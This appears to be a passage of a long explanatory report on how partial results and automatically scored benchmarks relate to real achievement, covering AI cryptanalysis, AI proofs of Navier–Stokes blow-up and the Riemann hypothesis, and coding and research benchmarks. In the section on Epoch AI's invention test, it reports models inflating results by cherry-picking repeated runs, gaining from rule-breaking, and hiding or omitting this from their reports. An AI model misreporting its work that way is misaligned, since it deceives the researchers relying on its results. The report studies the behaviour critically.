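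We can't calculate a success rate for MIM to compare with Mythos 5's 8.9%. *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the company reports selected successes and doesn't say how many schemes MIM failed to break. The test conditions may also have differed. 高 writes that MIM received public papers along with the code, whereas the agents in the main July test worked without papers on their targets. In July, supplying the attack paper helped Opus 4.8 a lot and Mythos 5 only a little, so access to papers could explain part of the improvement, but not all of it, because no paper contained a practical attack on Waterfall.

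The new breaks are easy to check. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) notes that the company released the papers and code, so anyone can run the programs and see whether they produce a collision or recover a key.

MiniMax also reported progress on problems outside the benchmark, some of them also weakened versions. In a public contest to break small instances of McEliece, a public-key scheme almost half a century old, it recovered 94 private keys, 55 of them previously unpublished. It advertises a speed-up of 43,400 times. 高 gives 1.8 seconds for the new program and 9.2 hours for the old record, a speed-up of about 18,000 times, so the larger figure must come from some other comparison. On the problem behind HAWK, according to Faisal, MIM needed 30 minutes on one core, while Anthropic had needed nearly four hours on 96. That is a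 big improvement in a known attack, but it is not new evidence about whether HAWK's design was sound.

The model also attacked ARADI, a block cipher the NSA published in 2024. 高 reports that earlier researchers had broken at most five rounds. According to 高, MIM recovered the full key from eight rounds in as little as 2.4 seconds, with theoretical attacks on nine to 12 rounds. An expert 高 consulted thought it too early to call the cipher broken, because the NSA hasn't explained how it chose the design.

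Some of MIM's other targets were newer. According to Faisal, it forged encrypted messages under a scheme called COLM and recovered keys from SBC-VOLE, a signature scheme presented at a 2025 conference. Waterfall, Blender and LOCKER were old competition entries that never became standards. Fluri and colleagues had suspected that entries like these had practical attacks no one had looked for. AES was also among the benchmark's targets, but TechNode notes that MiniMax's work doesn't establish an attack on it.

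## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis: weaker results followed by full ones

In 2026, AI systems proved weakened versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, and full solutions to both followed within four months. The full proofs mostly took a different route from the weaker ones. A partial theorem is a complete answer to a smaller question, and its truth doesn't show how far away the full theorem is. Later work can make it obsolete but not false, and other mathematicians can use it in their own proofs. A demonstration, by contrast, shows only what one system did on one occasion. IBM's 1954 program translated its sixty sentences, but that didn't guarantee it could translate another.

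### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists to forecast the weather. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. If it doesn't, the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. A Caltech article compares this to a simulated car that accelerates to 50 miles an hour, then to 60, then instantly to infinity. No real fluid can do that, so in a blow-up the equations would no longer describe a real fluid.

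Viscosity, the friction inside a fluid, tends to smooth out the fluid's motion. The simpler Euler equations leave out viscosity, so researchers often try ideas on them first.

In its official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. They differ in whether they allow an outside force, which is a push that doesn't come from the fluid itself, such as gravity or a propeller. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space (A) or in a repeating box (B). Statements C and D say that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force, the fluid doesn't stay smooth. A proof that a fluid can blow up, or stop being smooth, under such a force would therefore solve the official problem, but it would leave open whether a fluid can blow up on its own.

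Allowing a force gives the mathematician a lot of freedom. You can put almost any flow into the equations and add up the terms, and whatever is left over is the force that would produce that flow. It is hard to keep this force smooth while the speed goes to infinity, because enormous terms then have to cancel almost perfectly. If two terms reach 1,000,000 and −999,999, a force of 1 makes up the difference. Without a force, the terms have to cancel exactly, everywhere and at every moment.

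An unforced blow-up is therefore a stronger result. It proves statement C, with a force of zero, and also disproves statement A. Many mathematicians considered it the deeper question because, when a force acts on a fluid, the force may be what causes the blow-up. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, makes a similar point about walls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A fluid that blows up inside a container may do so because of the container, but "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff."

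### Years of easier versions

People had been solving weakened versions long before AI systems did. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid without viscosity in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and the flow appeared to blow up. In 2022, Hou and Jiajie Chen published a proof that it does. Their method, which uses a computer to find a likely blow-up and then accounts rigorously for every error, became the main approach to the equations for fluids with and without viscosity.

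In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014), Terence Tao changed the equation so that some of its solutions blow up, while keeping the energy identity and essentially all the size estimates that the real equation satisfies. His result rules out any proof of smoothness for the real equation that uses only those properties, because the same proof would apply to his version, where the conclusion is false. It does not show that real Navier–Stokes flows blow up.

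Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa took an unusual approach that didn't need computers. They built a flow in layers, adding smaller and faster ripples each time. Tao (2026) explains that the slower motion amplifies each ripple until it dominates the flow, in time for the next layer. By 2023 they had constructed a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a force. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the total force for infinitely many layers was not smooth, so the method did not meet the official conditions.

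### September: blow-up with a smooth force

On September 7, 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that, with a lot of help from AI, they had made the force smooth for the Euler equations and two related systems. *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the blog Quomodocumque, relays Tao's comment that in principle the method didn't seem far from working for Navier–Stokes too. About 12 hours after the announcement, OpenAI published a Navier–Stokes proof.

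OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on September 1 OpenAI researchers heard a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumor prompted OpenAI to run a new internal model on every open Millennium problem and several easier ones. The researchers later realized that the rumor was an exaggerated account of a result by Alpöge and Buckmaster for the Euler equations with a force.

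Nearly 100 AI agents solved one of the easier problems, Euler with no force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other big problems and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the effort began, and a computer-checked version took 17 hours more. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

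According to OpenAI's paper, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and blows up for every positive viscosity, while its energy stays finite. The blow-up happens in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. This proves statements C and D.

Success on a weakened version helped OpenAI decide where to focus, and the final proof followed within days. The announcement doesn't explain how much of the Euler argument that proof reuses. The two groups dispute the credit. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had benefited from work he and Alpöge did with its models, but OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released.

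### November: blow-up without a force

In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a September 2026 post on the blog What's new, Tao wrote that people widely expected a Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force to be possible, and that blow-up should be possible even without a force. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a computer-checked proof of the unforced result, again relying heavily on AI.

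It didn't extend the forced construction. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes two steps:

1. Use a computer to build an approximate solution that keeps repeating the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales.
2. Prove, by controlling the errors, that an exact solution exists close to it.

This approach grew out of Hou and Luo's work on fluid flow in a cylinder. In September, Tao (2026) called it the more "mainstream" approach when another group, using a neural network, published a promising candidate for an unforced Euler blow-up. He warned that proving the candidate stable might still take enormous effort. Alpöge and Buckmaster took about ten weeks to get from their forced Euler result to unforced Navier–Stokes.

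| Date | Equations | What made the problem easier | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Euler | No viscosity, a container | Chen and Hou |
| 2023 | Euler | No viscosity, a force that isn't smooth | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa |
| September 7, 2026 | Euler | No viscosity, a smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster |
| September 8, 2026 | Euler | No viscosity | OpenAI |
| September 8, 2026 | Navier–Stokes | A smooth force | OpenAI |
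| November 20, 2026 | Navier–Stokes | Nothing | Alpöge and Buckmaster |

A list of weakened versions ordered by difficulty does not necessarily show the order in which the ideas developed. In the table, the result in the last row draws more on the method in the first row than on the smooth-force proofs in between.

The forced proofs were better evidence of what the people and the AI systems could do. A team that could make the force smooth for the Euler equations, which specialists had been trying to do for years, was likely to make progress on the unforced problem, even by another method.

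### Where the zeros are

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about prime numbers, but it is stated in terms of a function called zeta. The function takes a point on a plane as its input, and the points where its value is 0 are its zeros. Some zeros are easy to find and don't matter here. All the others lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis. The hypothesis is that they all lie on the critical line, which runs up the middle of the strip at ½.

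The positions of the zeros limit how unevenly the primes can be spread. There are about 4 × 10^97 primes below 10^100. If every zero is on the line, the standard estimate of that number is off by at most roughly 10^50, so about the first half of its digits are right. If zeros could be as far right as 0.9, the error could be around 10^90, and only the first few digits would be reliable.

People have computed more than 12 trillion zeros and found them all on the line, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), an article on ai-today.org. But there are infinitely many zeros, and even a weak theorem can cover all of them at once, so mathematicians valued partial proofs more than longer computations.

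| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The first 12 trillion zeros are on the line | Any later zero could be off it |
| Claude's bound, August 2026 | At least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line | The other 32.8% could be anywhere in the strip |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October 2026 | No zeros lie in some strip along the edge | Zeros could be off the line, as long as they avoid the edge |
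| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Every zero in the strip is on the line | Nothing |

### From 41.6% to 67.2%

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. He contributed little beyond encouragement such as "believe in yourself." Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

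In 1973 Hugh Montgomery found techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced, but they worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Mathematicians had recently made them work without that assumption, and Claude got the new bound by combining this work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The proof uses a formula in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. An inequality based on averages then gives a minimum for the share of zeros on the line.

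An argument from averages can show that most zeros lie on the critical line, but it can't easily detect a single one that doesn't. Even a proof that 100% of zeros lie on the line would not prove the hypothesis, because exceptions could have been as rare as perfect squares are among whole numbers. The share of whole numbers that are squares shrinks toward 0% as you count higher, so in this sense 100% of whole numbers are not squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

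This is a good reason not to read 67.2% as two-thirds of the way to a proof. The earlier trend was no better a guide. In 1974, Norman Levinson proved that at least a third of the zeros are on the line, and it took until about 2020 to raise that bound to 41.6%. At that rate, reaching 100% would have taken more than 300 years. Anthropic wrote at the time that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

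### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On October 6, OpenAI published a proof that some strip along the edge of the critical strip contains no zeros. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a region that gets thinner higher up the critical strip. *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) discusses what follows from the new result, a weaker form of the hypothesis.

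Experts valued this result much more than the 67.2% bound. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin." Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the vast majority of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had therefore already supplied most of the benefit for anyone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof.

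A weakened version can be useful without being close to the full theorem. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis could have been the last big result for decades. But mathematicians had long expected its proof to require new concepts, and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." Some of the techniques were Dunn and Radziwiłł's own. This mattered for forecasting because if known ideas were enough for this problem, they might also be enough for the full hypothesis, and an AI system that had read the whole literature was well placed to combine them.

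### Which partial result led to the proof

Alpöge announced the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes result. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

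The proof is correct, but very few people understand it. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, and wrote that at first sight it seemed to draw on the full power of modern number theory. For now, the account of how it came about relies mostly on Alpöge's writing, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

By that account, the proof did not start from the 67.2% bound. Alpöge knew the bound well, since he was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who checked it in August. But his timeline for the proof begins on October 6, and the proof derives from a different method. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler argument that counts certain zeros several times over. Nobody knew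 how to do the same with whole numbers, because it would require something like taking the derivative of a number.

Alpöge says that he combined two ideas in a "toy setting" and guided Claude toward the real situation that resembled it. Claude then suggested how to imitate Stepanov's repeated counting, and "far outpaced" him near the end. So a weakened version did carry over to the full problem. Mathematicians had solved that version, an analogue of the full problem, decades earlier, and had spent most of the time since then trying and failing to transfer the proof.

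OpenAI also contributed a piece. In an argument about possible exceptional zeros from the October 6 release, Alpöge recognized Stepanov's method without the repeated counting. Few readers had reason to notice the argument, because a stronger theorem in the same release already covered its conclusion. A forecaster ranking OpenAI's results by strength would have put it well down the list, but its method turned out to matter more than its conclusion. It is less clear what the quasi-Riemann proof contributed.

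### What forecasters made of it

In August, Scientific American wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. That has held up as a judgment about the method behind the 67.2% bound, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict when the hypothesis would be solved.

Mowshowitz reports that in July the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was for a solution in the 2040s. By the week of the proof, after both partial theorems, it had moved only to 2035. He adds that some forecasters don't update their old numbers, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier, but still long after 2026. Claude did worse, answering 0.05% when asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

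Those forecasts gave too little weight to how quickly AI systems were improving and to how many approaches one system could try. They would have been reasonable if the next proof had to come from slowly extending the last one. The partial theorems used unrelated methods, but that mattered less for predicting when AI would solve the full problem than how close together the theorems came. Two systems from two companies had each produced a major result about the same function within two months, which would have been very surprising if AI were decades away from the full problem.

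Another concern was that the companies' lists of successes included only problems that happened to suit AI. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign, more than any other problem, so nobody can have picked it afterwards for being easy.

Within a week of the proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the central question of theoretical computer science. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

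### Partial theorems that still have no full one

Full theorems may not follow partial ones as soon on other problems as they did on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 the Taiwanese outlet Yam News listed two other Millennium problems, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Hodge conjecture, as open, although OpenAI had published partial results on each.

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. This equation has the solution x = 3, y = 5, and a standard procedure turns that solution into infinitely many others in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest, apart from a finite number of special ones. This curve has rank 1. The conjecture is that the behavior of a function similar to zeta determines the rank.

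In 2014 Manjul Bhargava, Christopher Skinner and Wei Zhang proved that more than 66% of elliptic curves satisfy this part of the conjecture. That figure is close to Claude's 67.2%, but twelve years later there is still no full proof. Their methods work only for curves of rank 0 or 1, a restriction that removed most of the difficulty, as the small vocabulary did in 1954. Mathematicians expect curves of higher rank to be so rare that they make up 0% of the total, so the proven share could reach 100% without covering the hardest cases.

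The Hodge conjecture is, roughly, that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller pieces that polynomials can also define. Solomon Lefschetz proved one important case in the 1920s, before W. V. D. Hodge had stated the general conjecture. A century later, nobody has extended Lefschetz's theorem to the whole problem.

Records for the rank of elliptic curves are weaker evidence still. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. It is not known whether ranks have an upper limit. A curve of rank 32 rules out any limit below 32, but people would expect to find one whether the limit is 40 or there is no limit. No number of new records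 can prove that ranks are unlimited, just as no number of computed zeros could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI's partial results on the two conjectures are recent, so the lack of a full proof doesn't yet give much reason to doubt that one will come soon. The older theorems of Lefschetz and of Bhargava and colleagues show that the wait can be long when mathematicians have no method for the remaining cases.

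### Ten Erdős problems

Even a correct proof may reveal little about the system that supplied it. Thomas Bloom maintains a website that tracks many of the thousands of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open ones. Within days Bloom pointed out that the model had found solutions in already published papers. RoboRhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation," and Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) adds that Weil deleted the post.

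The problems did have solutions, and finding them was useful, since Bloom had listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. But GPT-5 had shown skill at searching the literature, which the post presented as skill at solving problems. A system that couldn't do original mathematics could have produced the same ten answers. When Claude found its 67.2% bound the following year, it downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found it.

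The episode made some mathematicians warier of such claims, but it wasn't evidence that AI couldn't do original work. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allowed. Live in the Future (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians checked and refined the proof in a companion paper. Bloom was one of them. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative, although human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

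## Coding and research tasks scored by automatic tests

When a computer accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it has checked everything the theorem requires, but most software has no such check. A program that passes its tests has met only the requirements somebody wrote tests for, and the people who run a project usually want more. AI coding benchmarks often use real tasks but simplify the scoring. They mostly leave out these other requirements because automatic tests are cheap, quick and easy to repeat.

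### One task, from request to score

OpenAI released the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as a human-checked selection of tasks from an older benchmark that had included some impossible ones. OpenAI counted the ability to do this kind of coding work toward its risk rating for models that act on their own.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark's 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For each task, the model gets a copy of the project and an issue, which is usually a bug report or feature request, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs unit tests taken from the change that a human developer originally wrote. These tests are short programs that call the code with known inputs and check the results.

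*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes one such task in detail. The task comes from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and isn't part of SWE-bench Verified, but it is scored the same way.

1. The issue asks for a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters. JavaScript's built-in command counts units of storage, and a family emoji can take up 11 of them, so the command can cut an emoji in half.
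2. METR restored the library to its state before the human developer's change and gave it to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
3. The agent wrote a function that finds every boundary between visible characters and cuts at the two it needs.
4. The developer had written 26 test cases, which the agent never saw. One supplies a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, asks for the second character and expects the pizza. Others use empty text, Hindi or positions counted from the end.
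5. The change counts as a success only if it passes all 26. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeds.

The agent's function also checks that each input has the right type, which the developer's version doesn't do. A maintainer, who helps decide what goes into a project, might welcome this check or consider it clutter. The check can't affect the score, because none of the 26 test cases includes an input of the wrong type. The tests also don't measure whether the agent documented the function, wrote good tests of its own or followed the library's style.

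The benchmark also leaves out discussion between developers. OpenAI points out that developers wrote these issues and changes for each other, often with a lot of back-and-forth, so the request, the code and the tests don't always match. A developer can ask about an unclear request and revise inadequate code after review, but an agent on the benchmark gets one attempt.

### What maintainers thought of the same code

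METR tried 18 tasks, 15 from stdlib and three from a library called Hypothesis. The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a mistake in its main function. The staff estimated that fixing a passing change would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for the whole task.

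Four changes are too few to establish an acceptance rate, since zero out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. The judges also weren't the projects' own maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) fixed most of these problems in a larger study. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 issues. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. It also gave them 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model with a raw approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

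Even after this adjustment, the approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Some had poor style, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't fix the original problem.

METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

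| Model | Changes that passed the tests (95 issues) | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact times are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. But the gap is large for every model after the first, and METR considers it the most reliable part of this analysis.

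The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions and a chance to respond to feedback might fix many of the problems. It was also lenient in one respect, asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four passing changes had in 2025.

Approval by a maintainer is also an imperfect standard. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and 5,044 human changes to the same open-source projects. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. For example, if 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The same agent supplied about 70% of the fixes to its own work, so people didn't have to do much of the repair work.

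### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified was no longer suitable for measuring progress by the best models. According to Epoch AI, this was because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 of the full 500. A developer's tests may require a detail of the original change that isn't in the issue, so another good solution fails.

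These faults make very high scores hard to interpret. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed about 30 tasks and must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 with faulty tests. It may have guessed the details that the tests required or remembered the original changes from training. In either case, it could have passed these tasks without being better at programming than a model that failed them with a different correct solution.

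METR found that tests had wrongly rejected changes on only one of 27 issues, far fewer than OpenAI found. But METR hadn't chosen its issues at random, and OpenAI had deliberately examined the ones that were hard for models. In any case, faulty tests can't explain METR's whole gap. Even if every model's change deserved approval on all 82 tasks, and the three projects had their usual share of those tasks, the gap would shrink only from 24 points to about 8.

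### FrontierCode and the temptation to subtract

In June 2026 Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, introduced FrontierCode, a benchmark intended to cover what tests miss. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing FrontierCode* that it measures whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a checklist written by maintainers, which covers correct behavior, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

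Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 13.4% on the hardest group of tasks. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and in November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

The FrontierCode score and the 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified come from different models and different tasks, so the gap of about 45 points between them doesn't show how many AI-written changes pass the tests but fail review. Cognition looked for hard issues, so a model would probably do worse on FrontierCode even if only the tests counted. We also can't assume that a good developer would score 100% on FrontierCode, because METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human changes and FrontierCode has no similar human baseline.

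METR could subtract one score from the other because both were for the same changes. To do the same with FrontierCode, we would need to know how many of Fable 5.2's changes passed the hidden tests alone. Similarly, the rise from 13.4% to 49.1% doesn't measure five months of progress, because the 13.4% is for the hardest part of an older version.

FrontierCode is still a weakened version of real maintenance, because the checklist is fixed in advance and nobody discusses the change with its author. But it removes much less of the difficulty than SWE-bench Verified does, and a high score on it would be better evidence of useful work.

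### Inventing a training method

Many AI research tasks also have automatic scores. An agent might have to train a small model faster, or raise another model's score on a test. The AI company Prime Intellect tested models on one such task and found that they differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test for invention directly. The researchers chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a new training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The score was the new method's improvement over the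 existing one, as a percentage of SDPO's improvement.

Sol's method seemed to achieve 35%, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that came from breaking the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported inflated results because they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best ones. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically beat the true average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. Anyone using these models for research would have had to check every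 result.

Before Epoch AI finished writing up the test, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. For these models, the task was a weakened version of the original because they only had to carry out an idea they already knew, but they still didn't match the original result.

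The 15% figure doesn't mean Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher, because the test didn't give human teams the same task and computing budget. Epoch AI also chose a human method that had worked and that its inventors thought worth publishing, while most attempts to invent a training method fail, whoever makes them. The result is fairly strong evidence that these two models couldn't reliably produce innovations of this quality, but we can't tell from one target method how often they would succeed on others.

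### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Even Epoch AI's test gave the agents a number to improve. Researchers often have to decide what to measure, which evidence would answer a question and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, included these decisions by taking the central questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. One was about controlling the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyzes tables receives data unlike the data it was built for.

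An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, from 1 to 6. The agent's papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although people had to patch one bug in the agent software. Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand. Of the 11 who answered the question about engineering, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The group's predictions about the research itself were more accurate. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

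The agents mostly failed because of poor judgment. Both proposed ideas similar to the human authors' first ideas, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

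Each agent could also ask a separate AI reviewer to read its paper. In about 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it warned of many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer's record doesn't show that it could recognize good research, because it might have rejected a good paper too.

Unlike Epoch AI's agents, the agents in this study didn't inflate their results. They dropped attractive claims when the experiments contradicted them. They were trying to answer a question rather than raise a score, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models.

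Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Reviews at AI conferences are also inconsistent. In experiments where two committees judged the same submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Still, scores of 2 and 1 are low enough that ordinary disagreement probably doesn't explain them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, it had nearly all the same problems.

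### Have the gaps closed?

People who expect rapid progress can reasonably reply to these studies that models improve so quickly that a gap may close before anyone publishes a measurement of it, and that a simplified test can still show which models are better. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI that SWE-bench is "a reliable proxy" for coding ability, and that most people he meets at the leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems.

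METR's table gives a rough estimate of the delay in coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do eight-minute tasks in September 2025 when judged by maintainers. Models reached that level on the automatic tests somewhere between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so maintainers' approval lagged the test scores by about seven to 15 months. That delay is large for someone deciding whether to use a model today, but small for a forecast about the next decade.

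This delay may not stay constant. METR found that approval rates were rising about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence was weak, and most of the difference disappeared when METR looked only at the leading models. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, so the study can't show whether the models of 2026 have caught up.

Studies of working programmers have also had trouble keeping up with improvements in AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) recalls that AI tools made experienced developers 20% slower in early 2025, when the best models already solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. A later experiment gave unreliable results, partly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Their refusal suggests they found the tools more useful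 by then, but it doesn't show how much faster the tools made them.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the task, making a training script run faster, was scored automatically, so the result can't show whether the models' judgment had also improved.

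The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an assessment in which METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, AI systems can greatly speed up research without being able to do a whole project alone.

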